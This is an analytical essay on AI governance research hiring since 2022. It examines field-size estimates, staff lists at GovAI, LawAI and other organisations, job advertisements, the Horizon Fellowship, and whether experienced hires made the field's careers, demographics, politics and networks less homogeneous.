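# The hiring of experienced professionals in AI governance research since 2022, and whether it made the field less homogeneous

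## The field in 2022 and what would count as less homogeneous

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use advanced AI. The definition in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers both study and practice, from the local level to the global. That paper is about one policy tool, control over the computing power used for AI systems, but it mentions others, such as rules on training data and performance standards that a model must meet in tests. A much smaller field within AI governance is concerned with catastrophic risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm, through misuse, accident or systems pursuing unintended goals. Older writing calls this smaller field "long-term" AI governance. *A summary of current work in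 AI governance* (2023) also suggests "governance of advanced AI systems", because "long-term" implies that the decisions are far away.

Several kinds of organisation do this work. University centres include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was another until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Rethink Priorities are closer to think tanks. Advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute press for particular policies, and some AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own governance teams. Government institutes came last, with the British and American AI safety institutes dating from 2023 and the European AI Office from 2024. In 2022, neither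 the British and American governments nor the EU had a dedicated office hiring for this work.

The people working in the field in 2022 were few, mostly young, and closely tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022), Sam Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with EA roots that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance work, wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) for readers who already knew EA and its ideas about existential risk, and warned that others would find much of it hard to follow and easy to misread. The field also recruited through EA networks. Clarke listed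 GovAI, Open Philanthropy, EA Cambridge and three similar initiatives (SERI, CERI and CHERI) as the groups bringing people in, with general EA movement-building in the background. These groups used introductory material for undergraduates, online courses for junior people, and research fellowships. Recruiting this way mostly brings in people in their twenties who have read the same things and met one another.

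Even so, the field was not uniform. Clarke described a San Francisco Bay Area cluster that worried most about AI systems with the wrong goals and was culturally close to Silicon Valley, a Washington cluster that shared that city's habits, and a British cluster that worried about a wider range of dangers. A commenter on Clarke's post added that very few people at CSET approached the subject from a longtermist angle (the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what one should do now). How homogeneous the field was therefore depends a good deal on whether CSET is counted as part of it. Clarke also selected his 60 people by their motive, and any group defined by a shared belief will look homogeneous on that belief.

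### How many people

The most widely used estimates of the field's size come from two posts by Stephen McAleese. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that non-technical AI safety, which covers governance, policy and work about the field itself, had about 100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the number at about 500. If both estimates are accurate, non-technical AI safety grew about fivefold in three years.

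It probably didn't, or at least these numbers can't show that it did. The "100" is rounded up from 86, with a range of 41 to 203. A commenter who went through the list organisation by organisation argued for a figure nearer 55, even after adding two organisations that McAleese had undercounted or left out. McAleese accepted several of the corrections. The 2022 post also covered only people classed as researchers, while the 2025 post covered staff at a much longer list of organisations, including advocacy groups. The table below sorts the 489 FTE in the 2025 list by whether the employer appeared in the 2022 list, with totals added up from McAleese's two lists.

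| Employers | FTE, 2022 list | FTE, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve bodies on both lists | 76 | 166 |
| Ten bodies founded by 2021 but absent from the 2022 list | – | 107 |
| Three other bodies founded in 2022 | – | 21 |
| Twenty bodies dated 2023 or later | – | 195 |
| Unnamed others | 10 | – |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The twelve organisations on both lists roughly doubled in staff. Another 107 FTE are at organisations that already existed when McAleese made the first count, so their addition mostly reflects a change in what he counted. The organisations founded since then represent real growth, but 85 of their 195 FTE are in three government offices: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. It is debatable whether a civil servant in Brussels belongs to the same field as a GovAI research fellow.

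The individual rows have problems too. McAleese found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed what fraction of each staff worked on AI safety. This raised his count for the Leverhulme Centre from 4 to 25. A researcher who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of those 25 did relevant work, since the centre covers AI ethics and the humanities broadly. He expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese agreed that he might have set some of the fractions too high.

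The 2025 list, the best-known count of the field, leaves out the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and RAND, the large American policy research organisation that grew up around defence work. These are natural employers for lawyers, policy specialists and national-security staff, so the count misses people in the professions this report is about.

A rise from 100 to 500 in three years means growth of about 70% a year, but the 2025 post's own growth model gives about 30%, which would put the 2022 figure nearer 230. But the model overstates the field's past size because, as McAleese indicated in a reply to a reader, it gives an organisation the same headcount in its early years as it has now.

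Other sources don't settle the matter. In October and November 2022, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people whom its organisers had reason to believe knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 answered. That is consistent with a core of about a hundred people and a wider group around them, though people can know about a subject without working on it full time. McAleese's 2022 post also cites a figure of 450 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety in 2021, which is more than the 363 people, including technical staff, that he could find in the whole of AI safety a year later. At least one of these counts must use a loose definition of "working on". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA-linked careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has written that the organisation commissioned newer estimates of how many people work on AI risks, but that they remain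 unpublished. A doubling since 2022 is well supported, but any claim beyond that depends on who is counted as part of the field.

### Why policy work was suddenly in demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* says interest in regulating AI surged after that release and the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon after. It adds that talk of catastrophic risk became more prominent at the same time, which may have created opportunities for policy. Before then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, there were very few roles on the problems it considered most important, and working on AI governance largely meant researching early-stage ideas.

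Clarke's description of the work helps to explain why this changed the kind of person employers wanted. He placed the work on a spectrum. At one end, strategy researchers ask which goals would make a good outcome more likely, for instance by estimating when very powerful AI might arrive. Tactics researchers then look for plans that serve those goals. Policy developers turn a plan into a precise request to a particular government or company, worded to hold up in practice. Advocates take the request to the right person at the right time, and officials implement it. Clarke noted that the later stages involve less solitary thinking and more meetings to find out who has authority over a policy and what they want. He also noted that one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless.

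A clever graduate can do useful work on when powerful AI might arrive, but finding loopholes in a proposed regulation is a job for someone who has drafted regulations or litigated over them. While few legislators cared about AI governance, the field could manage with mostly researchers. Once governments started asking for proposals, it was short of people who knew how governments work.

The response was professionalization, which here means both hiring people with substantial prior careers outside the field and adopting the working norms of established professions. (The word is also used in discussions of certifying corporate AI compliance staff, which is a separate subject.) An experienced hire is someone who had at least five years in law, government, national security or industry before joining. The five-year cut-off is only a convenience. A community hire is someone who came in through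 EA or AI safety groups, courses, fellowships or personal contacts. Much of the later disagreement arises because the two categories overlap. A lawyer with ten years of practice, for example, may also have been going to EA meetings for those ten years.

Clarke had already described two ways the field might expand. In the "growth model", it gains many people who share its aims and have the relevant expertise. In the "metropolis model", which he took from Allan Dafoe, it builds dense connections to policymakers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers, and draws on their knowledge. Hiring a former Senate staffer fits the growth model if she becomes part of the field's community, and the metropolis model if she remains part of her own.

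### Four things that can be alike

"Homogeneous" can refer to at least four properties of a staff, and arguments about the field tend to slide between them.

Demographic homogeneity is similarity in gender, race, age, nationality, class or schooling. Career homogeneity is similarity in what people did before they joined the field. Ideological homogeneity is similarity in party politics, moral outlook, beliefs about AI risk and preferred remedies. A field can also be homogeneous in its personal networks, which include who knew whom beforehand, who vouched for whom, and whose fellowship or conference a candidate had attended.

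These properties are loosely correlated. Hiring older people with government careers will raise the average age almost by definition, and people from the military may hold different politics from people who studied philosophy at Oxford. But any one property can change without the others. A fellowship could admit equal numbers of men and women while taking all of them from EA student groups. A think tank could fill every post through open advertisement rather than personal contacts and still hire people who vote the same way, because few others applied.

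### Reduced or merely shifted

A staff can also change completely without becoming more varied. The Blau index, a standard measure of diversity across categories, makes the difference visible. Take the share of staff in each group, square each share, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1:

$$B = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The result is the probability that two people picked at random from the staff (the same person can be picked twice) belong to different groups. It is 0 when everyone is in one group, and its maximum is 1 − 1/*k* with *k* groups, or 0.50 with two.

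Suppose a staff is 80% philosophers and 20% lawyers. The index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. If the proportions flip to 20% philosophers and 80% lawyers, the index is still 0.32, because the dominant group has changed but the staff is just as homogeneous. The staff becomes less homogeneous only if the index rises, as it would with a 50/50 split, which gives 0.50.

One hiring policy can make a growing field more mixed at first and less mixed later. If a field starts with 80 philosophers and 20 lawyers, nobody leaves, and every new hire is a lawyer, the index rises from 0.32 to its maximum of 0.50 after 60 hires, when the two groups are equal. After 300 hires there are 80 philosophers and 320 lawyers, and the index is back at 0.32. Evidence that an organisation's first experienced hires broadened it is therefore a poor guide to the effect of later ones.

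The index has to be worked out separately for each property. Imagine a team of ten in which three male, left-leaning philosophers who arrived through EA make way for three male, left-leaning lawyers who also arrived through EA:

| Property | Before | Index | After | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 8 philosophers, 2 lawyers | 0.32 | 5 philosophers, 5 lawyers | 0.50 |
| Gender | 8 men, 2 women | 0.32 | 8 men, 2 women | 0.32 |
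| Politics | 9 left, 1 right | 0.18 | 9 left, 1 right | 0.18 |
| Route in | 9 through EA, 1 by open advert | 0.18 | 9 through EA, 1 by open advert | 0.18 |

In the table, the team's job histories have become more varied, but the other three rows have not changed. Whether the team counts as less homogeneous therefore depends on which rows are used to judge it.

One weakness of this measure is that it depends on the choice of categories. Splitting "lawyer" into "litigator" and "regulatory lawyer" can raise the index without any new hires. The measure also ignores how different the categories are, so a philosopher and an economist from the same college count as no more alike than a philosopher and a naval officer. The score also depends on whether it is calculated for each organisation or for the whole field. An organisation made up only of lawyers and another of the same size made up only of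 philosophers each score 0, but together they score 0.50, so the field could diversify while every organisation in it stayed homogeneous. The measure also shares the headcounts' boundary problem, since adding the Ada Lovelace Institute to the list of employers may make the field look more varied in 2025 than in 2022 even if no employer changed whom it hired.

The larger difficulty is that nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the field's staff by career, gender, politics or route of entry. Without those shares, the index is mostly useful because it requires anyone making a claim to specify which property changed and whether its spread widened or its centre moved.

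The hiring since 2022 has three competing interpretations. The first is that the field broadened because experienced hires brought careers, opinions and contacts that it had lacked. The second is that one narrow group replaced another, with Washington lawyers and national-security staff now as dominant, and as similar to one another, as the young effective altruists were. The third is that the new hires have different backgrounds, but the same funders and circle of acquaintances still decide who is considered.

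## Who was hired after 2022

Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing who joined. Think tanks' staff pages, annual reports and job advertisements make it fairly easy to establish that a former diplomat or litigator has entered the field. Establishing that she spent five years in her earlier profession is much harder, because staff biographies usually list previous employers without dates. Most of the people described below have the right kind of career to count as experienced hires, but only a few can be shown to meet the five-year threshold.

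Even so, the record is good enough to show that experienced hiring began before 2023. The main changes after 2022 were in its scale and the range of professions involved. Some of the people with the most substantial earlier careers came in one-year visiting roles, which affected how much they could change the organisations they joined.

### CSET and the starting date

A national-security professional ran one of the field's larger organisations more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had previously run IARPA, the agency that funds research for the American intelligence services. Dewey Murdick, who later succeeded him, had also managed programmes at IARPA.

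CSET also employed people from the field's own circles from the beginning. Helen Toner, one of its first staff members, came from Open Philanthropy. She sits on GovAI's board, and GovAI's *Team* page listed her as CSET's Director of Strategy in August 2025 and as its interim executive director in 2026.

CSET had experienced national-security staff from 2019, so experienced hiring looks like a more recent development only if CSET doesn't count as part of the field.

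GovAI also turned towards policy before the surge of public interest. In 2020 it had a core team of nine researchers, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators, according to its report for that year. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Anderljung (2022) argued in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. The new team would mainly develop policies and leave most of the advocacy to others.

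But GovAI was still advertising mostly for researchers. In its report for 2021, it made growing the team its main priority, starting with a Chief of Staff and some Research Fellows. GovAI advertised those two jobs on an undated openings page, apparently from about the same time, and promised the fellows considerable freedom to study open questions. The interest in policy therefore came before the recruitment of people who had worked in government.

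### Lawyers

The change is easiest to see among lawyers. Researchers at Harvard founded the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in late 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, to study how law could reduce existential risk and protect future generations. According to its annual report for 2022, its core team had 6.1 full-time equivalents, including 3.6 researchers.

The Project made four hires that year. Laurens Prins became Head of Legal Strategies, Mackenzie Arnold became Head of Strategy and Community Building, Matthijs Maas became a Senior Research Fellow in law and AI, and José Jaime Villalobos became an International Law and Policy Fellow. They appear to have been early-career lawyers and legal academics. Arnold was on leave for a judicial clerkship, which American lawyers usually do soon after law school, and Maas was turning his PhD thesis into a book. Villalobos was hired from within the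 community, whatever other experience he had, since he had started one of his research projects on the Project's own summer fellowship in 2021.

The Project wanted more senior people but struggled to find suitable candidates. It advertised three positions in early 2022 and filled one. Many applicants were highly qualified, but most were new to its priorities, and it described its main bottleneck as hiring senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. Lawyers in general showed plenty of interest. The Project's one-week summer institute for law and policy students and early-career professionals drew 473 applicants. Of these, 200 came from the world's top 20 law schools, and 85% of all applicants had little or no prior exposure to longtermism. For 2023, the Project hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in US law to work on advanced AI, if funding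 allowed.

LawAI has since dropped the Project's other subjects. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes the organisation as an independent think tank with three specialised teams, including one on US law and policy. Its staff includes Spencer Amdur, who clerked for a federal appeals judge and then worked as a litigator at the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Department of Justice, according to LawAI's *Spencer Amdur* page. The page gives no dates and mentions no earlier work on AI or existential risk. He is much closer to a practising American lawyer than anyone the Project hired in 2022.

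Not all of LawAI's newer lawyers have that kind of history. Charlie Bullock, a Senior Research Fellow on the US team, advises state and federal policymakers on AI. Stanford Law School's page on him mentions his Yale law degree and his time as an editor of a regulation journal, but no job before LawAI.

Cullen O'Keefe, LawAI's Director of Research, belongs to both the group with industry careers and the group already in the network. He was working at OpenAI in 2022, so he could be counted as a recruit from industry, but he was also on the Legal Priorities Project's board that year.

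GovAI also hired lawyers. According to its annual report for 2023, its staff in May 2024 included Peter Wills, who had clerked at the Supreme Court of Canada and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, and Jonas Schuett, who had moved from the Legal Priorities Project in 2022. By 2026 GovAI also had a general counsel, Emily Moore, to handle its own legal affairs. Her appointment is evidence that GovAI had adopted the working practices of an established institution, but it is weak evidence about who writes its research.

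### Civil servants and diplomats

Three of GovAI's researchers in May 2024 had worked for governments. Oliver Ritchie had advised ministers at HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, on subjects including tax reform, international negotiations and the response to COVID-19. Claire Dennis had been an American diplomat and a consultant in the office of the UN Secretary-General. Leonie Koessler had worked for the German government.

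Their research was related to the institutions they knew. Ritchie worked on British policy, Dennis on international governance, and Koessler on regulation, particularly the EU AI Act. One would expect this if GovAI wanted them for their knowledge of how governments work, although they may also have chosen familiar subjects themselves.

All three were Research Scholars, which at GovAI is a one-year visiting position.

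Government experience also entered the field through secondments of think tank staff to government. A think tank can gain a fair amount of experience this way without hiring any career civil servants. Markus Anderljung, who led GovAI's policy work, was on secondment to the British Cabinet Office in 2022 as a Senior Policy Specialist. In 2023 GovAI lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the British government was organising the first AI Safety Summit and setting up its AI Safety Institute.

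Counting the former government officials on staff pages would overstate the number of outsiders hired, because some of those officials started in AI governance research. Jade Leung, for example, helped to found GovAI, then worked at OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the Prime Minister. If she joined a think tank, she would be counted as a senior hire from government and industry, although she would be returning to the field she started in. The error would grow as more of the field's early members spent time in government.

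The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, is an example of hiring within the field. Hamish Hobbs, its Director of AI Policy in 2026, was a policy adviser at GovAI in August 2025, though he may have had a long career elsewhere before that. Jess Whittlestone, who seems to have preceded him as the centre's most senior AI policy specialist, is now a senior adviser there. Both are GovAI affiliates.

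### National security and politics

Rebecca Hersman is the most senior person in GovAI's staff records. She was a deputy assistant secretary of defense and later ran the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, so she meets the five-year threshold. GovAI's annual report for 2025 named her among 11 new Research Scholars (GovAI, 2026). She is now a Senior Research Scholar, a title nobody at GovAI held in May 2024 or August 2025.

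Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, became a GovAI affiliate between August 2025 and 2026. He also consults for RAND on AI. Affiliates are not staff, and most have full-time jobs elsewhere, so Danzig does not count as a hire, though his affiliation shows a connection with senior defence circles.

Some of RAND's recruits came from the existing field, even though RAND is the obvious place to look for people with national-security careers. Matheny, CSET's founding director, took charge of RAND in 2022. Lennart Heim, a specialist in the governance of computing power, joined GovAI as a winter fellow with what GovAI called "limited experience". He became a Research Scholar and a staff researcher there, then left to lead a technical governance workstream at RAND. GovAI described him as an advertisement for its talent programmes. Michael Aird, another GovAI affiliate, was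 RAND's Head of Talent in August 2025 and had moved to a philanthropic funder by 2026.

These two cases show that people who work at a defence research organisation have not necessarily had defence careers. An AI researcher at RAND may have spent twenty years in the Pentagon, or may have been on a GovAI fellowship four years earlier. Two cases are too few to establish how RAND recruits in general.

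Politicians have entered the field mainly as advocates. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who was later under secretary of the Army, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI legislation. His job differs from a research fellowship because his value to the group lies in his knowledge of Congress and his standing there. The kind of organisation therefore matters in judging whether the field has changed. In 2022, a former congressman who wanted to work full time on AI legislation had few employers to choose from.

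### Industry and technical staff

People from business make up a large share of GovAI's hires, but few of them do research. Of the eight non-research staff in May 2024, six had worked in the private sector. Ryan Fugate, the Head of Operations, had led teams in operations, product management and corporate development. Anna Ringvold, who ran hiring, had been an IT project manager in financial technology. Georg Arndt, the Chief of Staff, had been an economic consultant. Aquila Hassan had been a bridge engineer, and by 2026 had moved from a non-research role to research manager.

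On the research side, Ben Clifford had founded a start-up, run sales teams and worked in product management before he became a Research Scholar. His work at GovAI was practical too. He was project manager for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which involved thirty countries. Technical expertise mostly came from universities instead. Alan Chan was finishing a PhD in machine learning, and Ben Bucknall had degrees in mathematics and computational science. Sam Manning, an economist, had done research at OpenAI, and was the only one of the 25 whose biography mentioned a research job at an AI company. (Schuett had been an intern on Google DeepMind's policy team.)

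Meanwhile, people were leaving GovAI for AI companies. Two of the three notable departures in its 2023 report were to Anthropic, where Anne le Roux became chief of staff to the company's president and Emma Bluemke went to build new programmes. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had already gone to Google DeepMind. AI companies appear to have hired at least as many governance specialists from GovAI as it hired from them.

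### GovAI's staff in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The table counts the people on each GovAI staff list by job title. It starts in May 2024 because no list with biographies was found for 2022. It treats the director as a researcher and puts research managers in the last group because they run programmes.

| GovAI staff | May 2024 | August 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing researchers and policy advisers | 8 | 11 | 12 |
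| One-year scholars and visiting fellows | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Management, operations, hiring, communications | 8 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 25 | 38 | 60 |

GovAI more than doubled in about two years, but only 4 of the 35 additional people are standing researchers or policy advisers. Another 8 are visitors, and 23 are in the last group. Five people now work on hiring and the systems behind it, where one did in May 2024. (The 2024 figure of eight standing researchers is itself a little generous. It includes two professors whom GovAI did not officially employ, and Heim, who had left for RAND and kept an affiliation.)

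GovAI (2026) reports a different number, saying its research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025. Job titles match that figure only if the team includes some of the research managers or visitors. By either count, most of the organisation's growth since May 2024 has been outside its standing research staff.

Part of the explanation is that in 2024 GovAI planned to leave Effective Ventures, the EA-linked charity that had handled its legal and financial administration, and become independent in Britain and the United States. An independent organisation needs its own legal, accounts and personnel staff. Such hiring is professionalization in the sense of adopting established working norms, but it need not change who does the research.

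The standing researchers are a stable group. Of the twelve in 2026, eight were already on GovAI's list in May 2024. Two more, Sophie Williams and Matthew van der Merwe, had been Research Scholars before GovAI gave them longer-term posts. The other two, Bharat Chandar and Mary Clare McMahon, do not appear on the earlier lists.

The scholars turn over much faster, as expected with one-year posts. Of the nine in May 2024, only Chan, the machine-learning researcher, and John Halstead were on the staff in 2026. Halstead, a political philosopher who had worked at Founders Pledge and the Forethought Foundation, both closely linked to effective altruism, is now GovAI's Director of Research. None of the four who had come from governments or courts (Ritchie, Dennis, Koessler and Wills) was still there.

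In May 2024 nearly half the scholars had a background in government or the courts, but the people who went on to fill the standing research posts had other backgrounds. A staff page is therefore a poor guide to lasting change. The pattern supports only limited conclusions, because the numbers are tiny, the programme is meant to send people on to other jobs, and a former Treasury official may well have had better offers than a philosopher.

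#### How many were experienced hires

Only one of the 25 biographies from May 2024 shows five years of relevant work. It belongs to Gina Moss, the director's executive assistant, who had more than ten years' experience in industries from law and finance to film. Another 15 mention earlier work in government, law or business, but not how long it lasted. That work ranges from Dennis's diplomatic career to Halstead's job at a television company.

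The number of experienced hires at GovAI in May 2024 was probably between 1 and 16 out of 25, or 4% to 64%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows that precise figures based on staff biographies shouldn't be trusted. The true number is presumably well above one, since Dennis, Ritchie and Fugate all seem to have several years of work experience.

Not even a range can be calculated for 2026, because GovAI's page gives only names and titles. LawAI's headcount for 2022 is public, but its staff biographies from later years don't show how many staff it had in total, so no percentage can be calculated for it either.

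#### The junior intake grew faster

GovAI's seasonal fellowships last three months and are for early-stage researchers or people new to AI governance. GovAI had 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and planned for 37 in 2024. In 2025 it had 74, in cohorts in London and Washington. The number of fellows grew sixfold in three years, faster than any group of GovAI's staff over a comparable period.

Some of the fellows who were new to AI governance will have had earlier careers. In early 2023 GovAI piloted an eight-week programme for current and future policy practitioners in the US, and it later considered a separate one to help mid- to late-career professionals move into AI governance from neighbouring fields. But the fellowships are mainly an entry route, much like the ones the field relied on in 2022. Their numbers suggest that the inflow of newcomers grew at least as fast as the hiring of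 experienced people like Hersman and Amdur, so those two examples alone do not show that the field was getting older.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements should show whether employers came to want more experience, but this evidence is thin because the surviving advertisements are often undated and rarely for the same job.

GovAI's *Research Fellows*, an earlier advertisement, was for posts in Oxford at £60,000 to £80,000 a year. It is undated but must predate GovAI's recent move to offices in London and Washington. GovAI set no educational requirement, though it expected the most promising candidates to have several years of research or policy experience. It also wanted a deep interest in the lasting implications of AI and broad familiarity with the field. Promising researchers "who lack sufficient experience" might get a one-year Research Scholar position.

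When GovAI wrote the advertisement, the Research Scholar role was open to people not yet ready for a fellowship. By 2026, a former head of a Pentagon agency held a senior version of the title. GovAI was by then using the visiting post to bring in people both early and late in their careers, including some who would probably not want a permanent job at a think tank.

LawAI also uses the titles Research Scholar and Research Fellow. Its *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)* posting offers $100,000 to $121,000 for a scholar and $120,000 to $154,000 for a senior scholar, depending on experience and location. Both are one-year visiting roles, and LawAI refers people who want a long-term position to its Research Fellow posts. Amdur, the former litigator, is a Senior Research Scholar, while Bullock, whose biography lists no earlier job, is a Senior Research Fellow. Two people are too few to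 show a pattern, but GovAI also appointed people from government as scholars.

Advertisements for operations jobs are more explicit about experience. GovAI's recent advertisement for a Hiring Specialist requires previous work in hiring, personnel or a similar process-heavy role, while familiarity with the people and organisations in AI safety and governance is only "nice to have". The job pays £74,000 to £91,000 in London, more than GovAI had offered its Research Fellows in Oxford, though inflation and London prices account for some of the difference.

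In this advertisement, GovAI has made context (knowledge of the field's people, ideas and vocabulary) optional, but it still requires mission alignment (a commitment to reducing catastrophic AI risk, as judged by the employer). The first item on its list of essentials is excitement about using one's career to influence the lasting impact of AI, in line with the organisation's mission.

A hiring specialist needs less context than a researcher does, so GovAI's requirements for that role don't show that it has relaxed its demand for context in all roles. A proper test would compare advertisements for the same research post from 2021 and 2026. The Legal Priorities Project's report for 2022 comes closest to a baseline, and it describes a lack of context as enough to keep well-qualified lawyers out.

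GovAI can also be more selective than it once was. The advertisement describes the problem of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, which would mean accepting one in 500. At that rate, the field's composition depends much more on how employers choose among applicants than on who wants to join.

### The Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places specialists in emerging technology in the US government and in Washington think tanks. It has drawn criticism in the press and is often mentioned together with the think tanks' experienced hires. But while GovAI hired Ritchie for what he had learned in government, Horizon mostly takes specialists who have not worked in government and sends them there.

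Horizon's placements last one to two years. According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fellows first have ten weeks of part-time remote policy training, and Horizon funds their posts. Fellows have worked at the Department of Defense, the White House, the Department of Commerce and think tanks, and for Senate committees and members of the House. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* describes the aim as closing a gap between highly qualified technical experts and the government. Horizon covers biotechnology as well as AI, so not every fellow belongs in a count of AI governance staff.

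The programme has grown quickly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training 35 more for 2026, its largest cohort, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, which had a deadline of February 2026.

The fellows' level of experience is harder to determine. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* announcement mentions engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors among past fellows. The fellowship requires no policy experience. Competitive candidates generally know a lot about their area of technology, but they can demonstrate this through coursework, research projects or serious self-study as well as a job. The fellowship has tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, and the think-tank track has a junior version for recent graduates.

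The pay range also implies that seniority varies widely. The Rutgers jobs board lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Someone at the top of that range has probably had a substantial career, while someone at the bottom may be in a first or second job. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encouraged current students and recent graduates to apply for the 2027 cohort.

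Horizon's fellows can't all be counted as experienced hires. They include both a doctor with fifteen years of practice and a recent computer science graduate, and only the doctor brings a career from outside the field. Even the doctor would meet the five-year threshold only if medicine counted as industry. The programme is good evidence that more people with technical knowledge were entering Washington. Without a breakdown of each cohort by age and previous work, it is weak evidence that they were older or more experienced than those who joined the field before 2022.

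## The case that experienced hires broadened the field

The optimistic interpretation of these hires starts from the field's shortage of people who knew how governments and companies make decisions. That knowledge takes years to acquire, while a newcomer can learn the basics of AI risk in weeks. It should therefore be quicker to teach a Treasury official about AI than to give an AI researcher the official's knowledge of government. Because the official learned her trade elsewhere, she also brings assumptions, contacts and standards of evidence that the field lacked. A think tank that hires her should notice problems it used to miss and persuade people it used to be unable to reach.

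Employers have given fair evidence for the claims about skills and contacts. They have said much less about assumptions and standards of evidence, which matter most to whether the field's views became less homogeneous.

### What employers asked for

In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the published evidence on hiring, Zurek (2026) still considered Clarke's interviews the most comprehensive public account of what governance employers want.

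All of Clarke's organisations wanted people who could develop concrete proposals for what a government or company should do. Few people could write such proposals, and opportunities to get them adopted had become more frequent. The work requires judging whether a policy would do good on balance and working out what officials would have to do to carry it out. Think tanks wanted people who could produce a decision memo at short notice, and some AI companies wanted people who could build agreement among colleagues.

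Clarke listed familiarity with the relevant institution as a useful skill for this work, including knowing how its policymaking in practice differs from its formal process. He considered experience in or near the institution very helpful but not strictly necessary.

Clarke's interviewees also said that some junior researchers were comfortable with abstractions but knew too few facts, such as what powers an agency has, how companies train advanced models, or how the United States has regulated cybersecurity. Others wrote badly or struggled to break a complex question into useful parts. Clarke treated these complaints as anecdotes that apply only to some people. Employers could say much the same of new graduates in any research job, so the complaints are better evidence that the field was young than that its members shared a blind spot.

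*AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described twelve kinds of people whom Open Philanthropy's career-transition programme hoped to attract. They included someone with at least ten years of professional experience; a practising lawyer who knew technology, antitrust or liability law; a national-security expert who had worked on treaties; and a policy professional with years in Washington and, preferably, experience working with both parties.

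MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. For governance jobs, the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. In its autumn 2026 advertisement for a *Talent Program Manager*, GovAI wrote that "experienced talent" was much of what the field needs most. Its examples included policy advisers and research supervisors.

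The agreement among these accounts over three years carries some weight, but they are not independent. Zurek's review relied heavily on MATS and a few other prolific publishers, and the need it reported for experienced political operators came from unpublished data. Most of MATS's interviews concerned technical research. Zurek concluded that there is "close to zero" public information about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations. The public evidence consists of a few dozen conversations, many conducted by organisations that train or place candidates.

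### Years in government, weeks on AI

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* defines institutional knowledge as understanding which agencies do what, who the important staff are, how bills and rules come about, and what is politically possible at a given moment. People learn much of it on the job. MATS's interviewees went further and said that reading alone can't teach political timing, relationships across party lines or how to handle a bureaucracy.

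Courses on AI risk, by contrast, are short. BlueDot, a training organisation, offers a free 30-hour course on AI strategy and another on governance that takes six days full time. GovAI's eight-week US policy programme is part-time. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarises the answers of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025. Several of them said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can provide enough context for most jobs outside technical research, at least for someone who is talented or has one to three years' experience in a relevant skill. Clarke's interviewees had also warned junior researchers not to spend too much effort learning who does what in the field, because that is easy to pick up.

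But the same survey weakens the claim that institutional knowledge takes many years to acquire. It describes one to three years of general policy experience as "plenty" for someone entering an AI policy role, and that experience can include reading widely, legal work and contributing to public consultations. A graduate who left an EA student group and spent two years in a congressional office would meet that standard. She would not meet the five-year threshold for an experienced hire, and her education would be much like that of people already in the field.

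MATS's own remedy is to place people who are training for governance work in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, so that they acquire tacit knowledge there. This too would give the field more experience of government without recruiting career officials. The argument from institutional knowledge therefore supports either recruiting officials or giving trainees this experience, but only recruiting officials brings in outsiders.

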